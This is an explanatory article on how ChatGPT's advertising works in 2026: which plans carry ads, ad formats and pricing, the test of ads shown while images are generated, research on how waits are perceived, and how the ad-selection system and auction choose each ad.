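# Ads in ChatGPT during image generation

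## How did advertising in ChatGPT work before October 2026?

ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, answers questions in text and generates images on request. Generating an image takes a while, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced a test of ads shown during the wait. These ads use what OpenAI calls a visual ad format, which shows several images from one advertiser and stays on the screen until the user's own image is ready. Plainer ads had already been running below ChatGPT's text answers for eight months. Both kinds appear on the same two plans and fall under the same published principles.

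### Which plans carry ads

ChatGPT shows ads on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. The Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans have no ads, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

Go costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI had sold it in other countries since August 2025, at prices that vary in some markets, and brought it to the United States on 16 January 2026, the same day it announced the coming ads in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The next plan up, Plus, costs $20 a month on the price list published with the Go launch. Go subscribers see ads even though they pay for ChatGPT. The subscription mostly buys more use of the tools. As of November 2026, both Free and Go users have unlimited everyday text chats, according to *What is ChatGPT Go?*, but Go has higher limits on image generation, file uploads and data analysis.

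OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults in the United States who used its free and low-priced plans. It said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads would help fund infrastructure, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and keeping those plans fast and reliable is expensive. Canada, Australia and New Zealand came next, followed by the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI then announced 31 European countries together in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). By 31 August, it counted more than 40 countries in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

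On Free and Go, OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, in Temporary Chats (which neither use nor update ChatGPT's memory of the user), or in chats near sensitive subjects such as health or politics. Free users can also turn ads off if they accept tighter limits.

### The five principles

OpenAI published five advertising principles in its January announcement, before any ad had run, and has pointed to them at each expansion since. In substance they are:

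- *Mission alignment.* Advertising must support OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, by making AI more accessible.
- *Answer independence.* Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives, and they always stay separate from those answers and carry a clear label.
- *Conversation privacy.* OpenAI keeps users' conversations private from advertisers and never sells user data to them.
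- *Choice and control.* Users can turn off the personalisation of ads and clear the data behind it, and OpenAI will always offer some way to use ChatGPT without ads, including a paid plan.
- *Long-term value.* OpenAI does not optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, and it puts their trust and experience ahead of revenue.

### The standard ad

One of OpenAI's mock-ups from February shows roughly what the first ads looked like. A user asks for help with a potluck dinner, and ChatGPT replies with planning tips. A small card below the reply, visibly separate from it, advertises an enchilada kit from Heirloom Groceries and lists the price and cooking time. The mock-up also includes a note that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

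The first ad that anyone outside OpenAI reported seeing followed the same plan. Ashley Fletcher of the search-advertising company Adthena asked ChatGPT for the best way to book a weekend away, and an ad for the travel company Expedia appeared at the bottom of the first response. Fletcher remarked on how early the ad appeared, because some observers had predicted that ads would come only after some back-and-forth. Search Engine Roundtable (2026), a news site on search marketing, published the sighting about ten days after the test began.

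The advertiser supplies nearly all of the card's parts. Its name and favicon, the small logo that a browser shows beside a website's name, appear at the top, followed by a headline and a line or two of description. *Launch Campaigns*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, caps the headline at 50 characters and the description at 100, and recommends about half that or less for each. One square image of at most 1200 by 1200 pixels appears beside the text. Clicking the card takes the user to a landing page that the advertiser has chosen from its website. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's introduction for advertisers, lists the same parts and also places the card below the response.

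OpenAI adds the label to each ad. The label first read "Sponsored" and sat at the top left of the ad. By 29 June 2026, OpenAI had shortened it to "Ad" and moved it to the right-hand side. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) credited the search specialist Brodie Clark with noticing the change, and added that the wording and position of such labels can greatly affect how often people click on search ads. A menu on each ad lets the user hide it, report it, find out why it appeared, or pass it to ChatGPT to ask questions about it.

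### From one card to a carousel

For the first three months, every ad had this form. In May 2026, OpenAI began to vary the format. It emailed advertisers that a small subset of ads would carry a call-to-action button with a short instruction such as "Shop now", "Book now", "Sign up" or "Learn more". Mock-ups seen by the trade publication Digiday combined the button with a larger image.

Accounts differ on who chose the words on the button. Digiday, going by the mock-ups, said advertisers could personalise them. The Keyword, a marketing news site, reported from OpenAI's email that the system picked the button automatically, based on the ad's content and landing page. The email is the better guide to what users saw because it described a live test rather than a mock-up.

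Digiday also reported a separate ad format for online shops that May. The ads were portrait or landscape cards that showed the price and customer reviews from the shop's own data. Three or four portrait cards could fit side by side. OpenAI had just made it easier for retailers to create ads in bulk from a product feed, a file that lists everything a shop sells.

In the first week of August, OpenAI told advertisers that it was testing such a row. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Updates* (2026) described it as a carousel for product feed ads, with several products from one advertiser in a single unit, and reported that it was already live. Retailers could not choose the format. According to Digiday's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI's ad platform determined whether a user saw one product or several, much as it determined which ad to show. Digiday expected competing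 retailers to share a carousel eventually.

The carousel came close to the format that OpenAI would announce in October, because it already put several pictures from one advertiser into a single ad. But like the original card and the version with a button, it appeared below ChatGPT's finished response, so a user could read the answer and leave without looking further down. An ad during image generation appears before the result, when the user has nothing to read yet.

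### How advertisers buy ads, and the terms they use

OpenAI at first sold ads directly to a small group of advertisers, then let advertising agencies and technology firms buy them for their clients. On 5 May 2026 it began to open Ads Manager, a self-service site described in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). A business using the site sets a budget, enters the most it is willing to pay and uploads its ads. OpenAI's system controls where and when each ad appears.

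The basic unit of advertising is the impression, which is one showing of an ad to one user. If the same person sees the enchilada card below two different answers in one evening, that counts as two impressions. OpenAI reports impressions, clicks and the click-through rate to advertisers. *Measure Results*, its guide to those reports, defines the click-through rate as the percentage of impressions that led to a click.

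Advertisers can pay for either. CPM, short for "cost per mille", is the price of a thousand impressions. At a CPM of $20, to take a round number, 50,000 impressions cost $1,000. CPC, or cost per click, is the price of a single click: at a CPC of $4, an advertiser whose ad draws 200 clicks pays $800, however many people saw it. The click-through rate connects the two prices:

CPC = CPM ÷ (1,000 × click-through rate)

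Suppose an advertiser pays $20 for a thousand impressions. If one impression in a hundred leads to a click, the advertiser gets ten clicks, which works out to $2 each. If only one in a thousand does, the single click costs $20.

When people ignore an ad, the advertiser bears the loss under CPM, because it pays each time the ad is shown, while OpenAI bears it under CPC, because the advertiser pays only for clicks. OpenAI sold ads only by CPM in the first phase of the test and added CPC in May. OpenAI reported that by the end of August most campaigns used either CPC or bidding aimed at a further outcome, such as a purchase. An ad that many people see but few click is worth much less to these advertisers than to those who pay by CPM.

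ChatGPT at first had little ad inventory, meaning the places and moments in a product where an ad can appear. The Keyword reported that several advertisers in the early test could not spend their planned budgets because eligible users saw too few ads. In spring 2026, OpenAI increased the inventory by starting to show ads to people who use ChatGPT without logging in. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Have Begun Showing Up For Logged-Out Users* discussed this change alongside the same complaint from buyers.

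Ad load is how much advertising a person sees in a given amount of use. In The Keyword's report on logged-out users, for example, two ads appeared in one conversation of 10 to 15 minutes.

Ad inventory can grow without a rise in ad load. Ads for logged-out users added inventory this way, because they reached new people and left everyone else's conversations unchanged. Around the start of June, OpenAI began testing a placement that groups ads from different companies in a single unit. The Keyword wrote that this gives buyers more inventory without increasing the number of ads a user sees. That is true if each unit counts as one ad, but users see more advertisers below the answer than before.

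In July, ChatGPT showed two separate ad units below a single response, where earlier responses had at most one. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Showing Two Ads In Footer Of Results* includes screenshots.

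## What did OpenAI announce on 5 October 2026, and what did users then see?

OpenAI announced the visual ad format on 5 October 2026 and planned to begin testing it later that month. The first public sighting was on 10 November. Between those dates, OpenAI released details in several places, and some of the early press coverage got the format wrong.

### The announcement

OpenAI published the announcement, *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), at the start of Advertising Week New York, where its executives were due to meet marketers. According to Digiday's *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT ads more measurable*, advertisers had been making the same three complaints since February: they could not measure the ads properly, and they had too few formats and too little inventory for the money they wanted to spend. OpenAI responded to the first two with a list of measurement partners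 and the new format.

OpenAI described the format mainly as a benefit to users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Linking Visual Ads With ChatGPT Images* (2026) quotes it as saying that the ads would help people "imagine how products and services could fit into their lives". OpenAI said the pictures might offer ideas, show a product in use or show an experience the product makes possible. People could discover a brand, learn what sets it apart and decide what to buy, while advertisers could tell their story through images. This is a reason to put several pictures in an ad, but it does not explain why the ad should appear during image generation, since the same pictures could run below a text answer.

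The test was to start in the United States with an initial group of advertisers, according to the summary in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Marketing Brew's *OpenAI rolls out new visual ad format, measurement tools for ChatGPT ads* added that the test would cover image generation on the Free and Go plans. Makers of rival image generators were probably not in the first group. In September, PYMNTS covered reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting ads from companies whose image or audio tools compete with its own.

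OpenAI also promised to label the ads clearly and keep them separate from the requested image, and it repeated its promise of answer independence. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* noted that the company also said it would experiment with more ad formats.

The post included a mock-up of two phone screens showing ads for a fictional shop, Heirloom Grocery, during image generation. The ads have product pictures and "Learn more" buttons. The shop is apparently the one that advertised an enchilada kit in OpenAI's February mock-up, where it was called Heirloom Groceries.

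### What happens on the screen

When a user on the Free or Go plan asks ChatGPT for an image, ChatGPT displays a progress graphic. An ad may then appear below the graphic and above the text box. *Nem o ChatGPT escapa*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, described this position based on OpenAI's presentation of the format. The ads that people saw in November had the heading "Here's an ad while we create your image."

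According to OpenAI's help page, selecting the ad opens the advertiser's link, and the ad disappears once ChatGPT has finished the user's image.

Users can therefore view the ad only until the image is ready, even if they are still looking through the ad's pictures. ChatGPT's ad settings include a history of ads the user has viewed or interacted with, but OpenAI does not specify on the help page whether this includes ads shown during image generation.

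### From the plan to the first sightings

The format was still to come when OpenAI emailed advertisers about changes to the look of its ads late on a Friday, apparently 16 October. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads New Visual Ad Formats* reproduced the list: wider cards, larger images on desktop computers, full-width images on phones and, "soon", a multi-image visual format. OpenAI added that these tests used advertisers' existing campaigns and creative (an ad's pictures and text). A wider card can easily reuse an existing ad's creative, but a standard ad has only one image, so a multi-image ad would need either new pictures or a combination of pictures from several of the advertiser's ads.

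By 23 October, OpenAI had written on its help page that it was "currently testing a multi-image visual ad format during image generation," though elsewhere on the page it wrote that the format "will appear" then. The page is good evidence that the test had formally begun, but weaker evidence that many users were already seeing the ads.

On Monday 26 October, OpenAI opened a beta test of a multi-image ad format to advertisers in Ads Manager. Under the rules in its advertiser guide, *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026), an advertiser uploads four to six square images and supplies one web address. Every image links to that address, and the only button available is "Learn more". The headline and description follow the same rules as in a single-image ad. On Friday 30 October, OpenAI emailed advertisers to say that the beta was open to all of them, as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI's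 ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads*.

OpenAI has not confirmed that the beta supplies the ads shown during image generation. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default* treated the two as separate, and OpenAI's guide does not specify where multi-image ads appear. They can evidently run below answers too, because the ad unit there may contain one or several images, according to OpenAI's help page. Still, the two kinds of ad are very similar. Both combine several images from one advertiser with a single link, and the "Learn more" button in the beta matches the one in the October mock-up. Most likely, advertisers upload one kind of ad and OpenAI can show it in either place.

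On 10 November, Juozas Kaziukėnas posted a screenshot on X of an ad that ChatGPT had shown him while it generated an image, and wrote that he had started seeing such ads that day. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) describes a later request for an image that also produced an ad, with the same heading. That ad disappeared when the image was ready, as OpenAI had described.

These two accounts show that the ads were live, but they give little indication of how many people were seeing them. They also don't show when the test started, because a small group of users could have seen the ads in late October without anyone reporting it.

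The ad in Kaziukėnas's screenshot was for pet food, though he said his conversation "had nothing to do with dogs or pet food". The mismatch alone does not show how ChatGPT chose the ad. An earlier chat could have influenced the choice if ads personalisation was on, but Kaziukėnas did not mention his settings.

Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions* summarises OpenAI's product update of 26 November, which covered changes to ChatGPT ads in general but included no news of the test. One change was that single-image ads now show a "Learn more" link by default.

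### Errors in the early reports

Journalists writing on 5 October had OpenAI's post and mock-up, but no live ad to examine. Several accounts from that day conflict with what OpenAI later wrote on its help page and with what users saw.

The most common error concerned timing. The ad disappears when the image is ready, so the two are not meant to be on the screen together. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI launches visual ads that appear alongside image generation results* (2026) reported that the ads followed the finished image, and praised this choice for not interrupting the generation process. Less than three hours earlier, the same site had published *ChatGPT's new ad format fills the image generation loading screen* (2026), which had the timing right. On the Spanish-language site Hipertextual, Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT mostrará anuncios cada que generes una imagen*, also wrongly placed the ads next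 to generated images.

The earlier gen-ai.news story made a different mistake by calling the ads shoppable product carousels. ChatGPT did have product carousels by then, but those appear below answers, and OpenAI fills them from retailers' product feeds. A multi-image ad in the October beta instead uses pictures that the advertiser has uploaded, all with the same link. The pictures can show one product from several angles, or a holiday or a finished meal, and need not show a range of products. The ad format may well look like a carousel, but OpenAI has not described it as a display of goods for sale.

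OpenAI had promised only a test later in the month, but gen-ai.news wrote on 5 October that the ads had begun, and the page title of Miranda's article also said ChatGPT was already showing them. Miranda's headline said ads would appear every time a user generated an image, whereas OpenAI wrote on its help page that users "may" see one.

Other accounts exaggerated how new the ads were. The standard ad has had a picture from the start, and in October OpenAI changed the number of pictures and when the ad appears. gen-ai.news called the ads OpenAI's first known move into advertising, even though the first ads had run eight months earlier. Engadget wrote that OpenAI was adding visuals, and Digiday contrasted the new format with a text ad, although it had just listed an image as part of the existing ad.

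Two descriptions of the test's scope also need correcting. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, wrote that the ads show "when prompts are processing" before specifying that they would start with image generation. OpenAI had not announced a test of ads while users wait for a text answer. Pplware wrote that the test targeted users of the free plan, but it also included Go subscribers.

### What OpenAI left unstated

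Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* reported that OpenAI had shared no details of targeting, pricing, creative requirements or reporting for the new format. The publication attributed this to the small number of advertisers in the test. OpenAI has since shared some of these details for multi-image ads in general, but not for those shown during image generation.

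If the ads come from the October beta, its rules on square images and a single link apply to them. Since 30 October, OpenAI's system has by default been able to rewrite an ad's text, resize its images and change the page it links to. It remains unclear whether this applies to multi-image ads. Search Engine Journal checked OpenAI's guidance on 30 October and found no indication either way.

OpenAI has not described any way for advertisers to choose or exclude image generation as a placement. At the start of November, its introduction for advertisers still listed only one place where ads appear, the space below responses.

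OpenAI has not published a separate price for ads shown during image generation. According to its guide, multi-image ads can run in campaigns that aim for views, clicks or conversions (such as purchases or sign-ups). An advertiser cannot tell from this whether an impression during image generation costs more or less than one below an answer.

Reporting has the same gap, as OpenAI lists no breakdown by placement, which an advertiser would need to compare ads during image generation with ads below answers. The figures it lists for Ads Manager include impressions, clicks, spending, average prices and conversions. The November update added reach, an estimate of how many different people saw an advertiser's ads, and frequency, the average number of times each person saw them.

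There is no public figure for how often the ads appear. Search Engine Roundtable implied that every image request brings one, but it based this only on its own test and Kaziukėnas's post. OpenAI has announced no limit, so someone who revises a picture ten times might see anywhere from one ad to ten.

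## Why show an ad while an image is being made?

OpenAI has not explained why it chose this moment, but users waiting for an image have time to spare and little to look at, and advertisers wanted more ad space than ChatGPT had. How bad the ads are for users depends largely on whether they lengthen the wait.

### Why an image takes longer than the first words of an answer

ChatGPT writes text in order, as tokens (words or pieces of words), and displays them as the model produces them. The user can read the first sentence before the rest is written. Some answers begin with a pause while the model reasons or searches the web, but once text starts to appear, most people have something to read until the answer is finished.

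An image model also works in steps, but the early steps give the person waiting little they can use. OpenAI has not published the design of its current image model, but it demonstrated an earlier one with a picture of a whiteboard, on which a rough diagram runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels. If the current model works similarly, the transformer (the kind of network behind language models) first produces tokens that represent the picture in compressed form. The diffusion stage then turns them into pixels, typically by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time across the whole canvas. Halfway through that stage, a birthday card is still blurred all over. Its lettering, which may decide whether the card is usable, becomes sharp only near the end.

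OpenAI's API, which lets developers use its models in their own products, can send partial images while an edit is under way, according to OpenAI's *Images* reference page. A preview may show early on that the composition is wrong, but the user still has to wait for a picture they can print or send to a friend.

The main difference between text and an image is that people can start reading text while ChatGPT is still writing it. The amount of output can be similar. In one test, a detailed slide took 1,413 tokens, about as many as a thousand-word text.

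### How long users wait

OpenAI released its current image model on 8 September 2026, four weeks before it announced the ads. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that generation takes up to 50% less time than with Images 2.0, but gives no times in seconds.

The two API versions are Flare, which OpenAI built for speed, and Sunburst, which is slower and meant for more demanding work. Tosea, a company that sells an AI tool for making slides, measured both within hours of the release. Its *How to Use GPT Image 2.5* (2026) compares them with the previous model, GPT Image 2, at equal numbers of output tokens.

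| Model | Mean for five slides | One slide at the highest setting tested at that size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 37.3 seconds | 82.9 seconds |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 27.7 seconds | 59.8 seconds |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 19.7 seconds | 33.7 seconds |

Flare is probably the closest guide to ChatGPT, because OpenAI says it brings the same speed improvements to the API. But Tosea's slides were large, full of text and based on reference images. Response times depend on all of these and on the quality setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*. A ChatGPT user might wait around 20 seconds for a detailed picture and less for a simple one. That is long for the web. In research on loading screens described by Stanford University (2025), the average wait across 100 websites was 5.7 seconds.

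### A new position for ads

Shamsul Chowdhury, who oversees paid social advertising at the agency Zeno Group, told Digiday in October that ChatGPT was short of ad space. People send ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day, he said, while Google handles about 15 billion searches. Google also has several places for ads on a page, while ChatGPT had only one. Many Google searches carry no ads, so the totals aren't a direct measure of ad space, but ChatGPT would find it hard to make up a sixfold difference in volume with one ad position.

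OpenAI had already tried to fit more below each answer, with product carousels and sometimes a second ad unit, but each addition makes the material there longer. An ad during image generation uses a part of the screen that would otherwise be nearly empty, then disappears, so it doesn't lengthen the finished conversation.

Image generation could provide many chances to show ads. People create more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, or roughly 430 million a day, which is about one for every six prompts on Chowdhury's figure. Fewer of those images could carry an ad, because the total includes images made through the API and by subscribers who see no ads, and the test covers only the United States. Still, Search Engine Journal pointed out that the placement extends advertising to people who come to ChatGPT to make pictures rather than to ask questions or research purchases.

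The other reason to show an ad during the wait is that users may be more likely to notice it. Pplware contrasted waiting for an image with making a text request, where the user's attention goes to the answer almost immediately. But 20 seconds is long enough to switch to another app and miss the ad.

### Does something to look at make a wait feel shorter?

Businesses have long tried to make waiting more bearable by giving people something to do. Maister (1985), in *The Psychology of Waiting Lines*, retold the story of a hotel group whose guests complained about slow lifts. The hotels put mirrors near the lifts, guests checked their appearance while they waited, and complaints fell substantially although the lifts were no faster. Restaurants hand out menus for the same reason, or turn the waiting area into a bar, which also brings in money.

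Maister said a good distraction should be worth something in itself and relate to the service that follows. He thought music on a telephone line annoys many callers because it has nothing to do with their call. His favourite counterexample was a sports team that played highlights of the previous week's game to people on hold. When one caller was put through, he shouted to be put back on hold because a player was about to score.

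The essay relies on anecdotes, and Maister hoped that others would test its propositions. Scientific American reported one such test by Dan Zakay of Tel Aviv University. Fifty people waited with nothing to do, and another 50 waited for the same length of time with a television. On average, the television group's estimate of the wait was half the idle group's.

Online, filling a wait can make it feel longer instead of shorter. *When Filling the Wait Makes It Feel Longer* (Hong, Hess and Hardin, 2013) reports two studies on an experimental travel website that varied the length of the delay and what people saw during it. Pictures made longer waits seem shorter and less annoying, and more content worked better than less. But adding a picture to a shorter wait could make it seem longer.

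People judge short and long waits differently. They estimate the length of a short wait afterward from what they remember, so a picture makes it seem longer. During a long wait, they start to notice time passing, so a distraction makes it feel shorter. Content that reminded people of the time tended to make the wait feel longer.

A later experiment found no such reversal. *The Online Waiting Experience* (Lee, Chen and Hess, 2017) tested progress bars on 1,025 participants and found that distractions made both short and long waits seem shorter. The distractions were animation of the bar and changes in how fast it filled. These add less to remember than a photograph does, which may explain the difference.

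Generating an image takes around 20 seconds, which is probably long enough for a distraction like an ad to make the wait feel shorter. If OpenAI's models become much faster, an ad could make the short wait feel longer.

### Why visible work helps

Ryan Buell and Michael Norton of Harvard showed people the work being done for them, rather than distracting them from the wait. In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), they first had 266 participants search for flights on a simulated travel site. Some got results instantly. Others waited between 10 and 60 seconds, watching either a plain progress bar or the same bar with a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found. All received identical results. Among those who waited, participants who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

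In a second experiment, 118 people used two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute.

The third experiment, with 143 participants, tested whether information alone could account for this. After a 30-second wait, people who had watched the search rated the service at 5.13, people who had seen a list of sites beforehand at 4.49, and people who had seen neither at 3.82. Statistical analysis supported Buell and Norton's explanation that visible effort makes customers grateful and their gratitude raises their opinion of the service. In a fourth experiment, they varied whether the site searched 3 or 36 other sites, and the number had no significant effect on perceived value.

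These results give little support for showing ads, because a picture of pet food doesn't show users that ChatGPT is working for them. An ad may even distract from the progress graphic, the only visible sign that ChatGPT is working on the picture. OpenAI could have used the same space for notes on the stages of the image, though these would earn it no money.

The ad's heading explains the delay, and Maister argued that unexplained waits feel longer. But the heading doesn't show how long the delay will last. *Counting the Wait* (Tan and Nov, 2026) found that people with no time display felt they had waited longer and were less sure what was happening. Showing the time remaining caused more frustration than showing the time elapsed, so a countdown isn't an obvious remedy.

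None of these experiments tested a paid ad that the user had not asked for. A television programme is entertainment, and a holiday photo on a travel site relates to the trip. An ad can meet Maister's conditions, for instance if someone designing a new kitchen sees pictures of tiles. An unrelated ad is more like hold music, with the added irritation of a sales pitch. The research therefore suggests that an ad may make a 20-second wait feel shorter if it interests the user, but gives no reason to expect this of ads in general.

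### How it compares with ads before videos and in games

gen-ai.news argued that the placement feels less like a forced break than a pre-roll, the ad that runs before an online video. The reason lies in what happens without the ad. A video is normally ready to play when the viewer clicks on it, so the pre-roll creates the wait. The viewer gets the video when the ad ends or a skip button appears, however fast the connection is.

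Mobile games often show a full-screen ad between levels. The ad may fill a short wait while the next level loads, but it commonly stays until a timer runs out or the player closes it, which can add a longer wait. ChatGPT's ad sits below the progress graphic instead of covering the screen.

The ad in ChatGPT is designed to fill time the user would spend waiting anyway. The wait lasts as long as the image takes to generate, and the user doesn't have to close the ad or watch it for a minimum time. Comparing it to a pre-roll ad would be fair if ChatGPT delayed a finished image to keep the ad on screen, but nothing in OpenAI's description or the November sightings suggests that it does.

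### Does OpenAI now have a reason to keep images slow?

Before the ads, a slow image lost OpenAI goodwill and earned it nothing. Now the wait can bring in money, and an image that appeared in two seconds would leave hardly any time for an ad. Short waits are a bigger problem if the ads come from the October beta, because each of those has four to six pictures. A user who waits 20 seconds could spend three to five seconds on each picture, but one who waits ten seconds could spend only about two.

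Advertisers pay for impressions, clicks or further outcomes, not for the number of seconds an ad is on screen. Once someone has seen the ad, a longer wait earns OpenAI nothing more from an advertiser who pays per thousand impressions (CPM), though it may raise the chance of a click. OpenAI therefore has some reason to keep the wait long enough for people to see the ad, but much less reason to make it longer.

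Faster image generation can create more chances to show ads. Suppose someone spends ten minutes making pictures and takes 20 seconds to think between requests. Cutting the wait for each picture from 40 seconds to 20 would let that person make 15 pictures instead of ten. The gain shrinks if people stop as soon as they have the picture they wanted.

Competition also puts pressure on OpenAI to generate images quickly. In a pilot survey for the loading-screen research, 45% of respondents said they had left a site or app when they had to wait. Someone who leaves ChatGPT can make the picture elsewhere. In *ChatGPT Images Gets Major Upgrade As OpenAI Targets Google’s Nano Banana Pro*, Arora (2025) interpreted OpenAI's December 2025 upgrade as a response to a Google model that had attracted attention partly for its speed.

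OpenAI said that upgrade generated images up to four times faster, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT images 4x faster and easier on the eyes*. The September 2026 model then cut the time again for users on every plan. OpenAI was almost certainly preparing the new ads by then, so the prospect of selling ads during the wait did not stop it from giving Free users a faster model. This is good evidence about that release but weaker evidence about later ones, when OpenAI will know how much revenue those ads bring in.

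Fortune (2026) described running frontier models as "brutally expensive" when OpenAI first announced ads. Keeping chips busy for longer than a picture requires would waste money, but OpenAI can save money by giving Free and Go users fewer chips, which makes their requests wait longer in a queue. Ads make that queue less costly to OpenAI, so engineers would have less reason to fix it when it is slow. This is the most plausible way for the incentive to work, because nobody would have to slow anything down deliberately.

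OpenAI's pledge not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT only partly protects users. It most naturally covers attempts to keep people chatting, so OpenAI could honour it without shortening image waits. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, went somewhat further at the Cannes advertising festival in June 2026, where, according to AdExchanger, she said ads should be judged by whether they help people get things done. By that standard, a faster picture should matter more than a longer look at an ad, but OpenAI has set no target for generation speed that outsiders could check.

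Outsiders could still look for signs that the incentive affects wait times. Because the test is limited to the United States, they could send the same prompts from Free accounts there and in countries without these ads, and repeat this over several months. If waits grew only in the United States, or fell only in the other countries, the ads would be a likely cause. Comparing Free with Plus would tell them less, since paying customers may get faster service for ordinary reasons. But a future speed-up that reached Plus but neither of the plans with ads would need an explanation.

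A deliberate delay should leave clearer evidence. For example, even simple pictures might take at least ten seconds on accounts with ads but finish sooner on accounts without them. A browser's network log might also show that the finished picture reached the user's computer before the ad disappeared, although this test would miss a picture held back on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI has the records to settle the question and could publish typical generation times for each plan, with and without an ad.

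## How does ChatGPT choose the ad, and what does it use about the user?

OpenAI chooses each ad in ChatGPT with a system that runs separately from the model that answers. Its engineering leads Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam described the system in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance*, a post on OpenAI's *Engineering* page dated 21 October 2026. The post covers ChatGPT ads in general. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that ads during image generation go through the same steps, though they probably do.

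### From a conversation to a list of candidates

Suppose a user on the Free plan asks for an invitation to a sister's 30th birthday with a hiking theme and mentions that the guests will walk up to a lake for a picnic. The steps in this example follow OpenAI's account.

Automated checks called placement guardrails first determine whether the conversation is suitable for advertising. A conversation about a birthday walk should pass easily.

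A language model that OpenAI calls the orchestrator then reads the conversation and writes a summary of it. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the orchestrator as a custom model that interprets what a user wants over several turns. Most ad systems respond to one search at a time, so they would miss a need that becomes clear only over several messages.

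The orchestrator writes one or more search queries from its summary. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* repeats an example from the post in which a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The system may then search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two subjects. For the invitation, the orchestrator might write "gear for a birthday picnic on a hike", although the user wanted a picture and didn't mention buying gear.

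To find ads that fit the query, the system uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few of them stand for anything a person could name. A toy version with three named numbers shows the principle. To compare two lists, multiply the numbers in each column and add up the results:

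| Text | Celebration | Outdoors | Finance | Match with the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: gear for a birthday picnic on a hike | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | |
| Ad for a picnic set | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Ad for balloons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ad for tax software | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The picnic set matches well even if its ad never uses the word "birthday". Comparing the query with every ad would be slow, so the system uses what EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) calls approximate-neighbor indexes. These search only the most promising groups of ads, which is much faster but occasionally misses the best match.

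Advertisers influence this stage through the ad's title and text, its landing page and context hints, which are short descriptions of situations where the ad might help. The picnic shop could write that its products suit people planning an outdoor party. OpenAI recommends describing customers' needs instead of listing keywords. The hints guide the matching but can't guarantee that an ad will appear in a conversation or prevent it from appearing.

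This kind of search returns candidate ads, some of them poor matches. According to EconoTimes, a language model interprets the chat in a separate step that selects the candidates. The system also filters the ads and scores those that remain. The published accounts don't list the filters, but some follow from OpenAI's other rules. For example, the system should remove an ad whose campaign is restricted to Canada if the user is in Ohio.

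Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that the system scores ads by predicting clicks and conversions, partly from the user's preference for certain brands. It also considers whether the product would add anything useful. A traveller who plans to drive their own car shouldn't see an ad for a rental car, even if the words match well. The brand's popularity, the quality of its landing page and the uniqueness of its offer can also affect the score.

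### Why the highest bid can lose

The top candidates enter an auction, which picks the winner and sets the price. Many online ad auctions rank pay-per-click ads by what one impression is likely to earn:

Expected value of an impression = bid per click × chance of a click

Suppose a clothing brand bids $4 per click for the hiking conversation, and the system estimates that its ad has a 0.5% chance of a click. An impression is worth 2 cents. The picnic shop bids $2, but its ad has a 1.5% chance of a click, so an impression is worth 3 cents and the shop wins.

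Awan said OpenAI's pricing is "very similar" to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays only what it needs to beat the runner-up. In a simple version, the picnic shop has to match 2 cents per impression, or about $1.33 per click at its click rate. Raising its bid to $3 wouldn't change that price, and cutting it to $1.20 would lose the auction. The shop therefore does best by bidding what a click is worth to it, and Awan said the design is meant to encourage this kind of honest bidding. Advertisers can also give OpenAI a budget and a goal and let its system bid for them.

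OpenAI's descriptions of the role of money in choosing ads differ slightly. AdExchanger reports that the orchestrator first confirms that an ad offers value to the user and only then considers its value to the advertiser. That sounds like a minimum standard, after which ads could compete on money alone. OpenAI's help page describes a combination of factors that includes relevance and bids, so a very relevant ad could keep its advantage throughout. OpenAI has not published its formula, so nobody outside the company can tell how much more an advertiser must bid to beat a more useful ad. The chance of a click is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since people click on things that turn out to be a waste of time.

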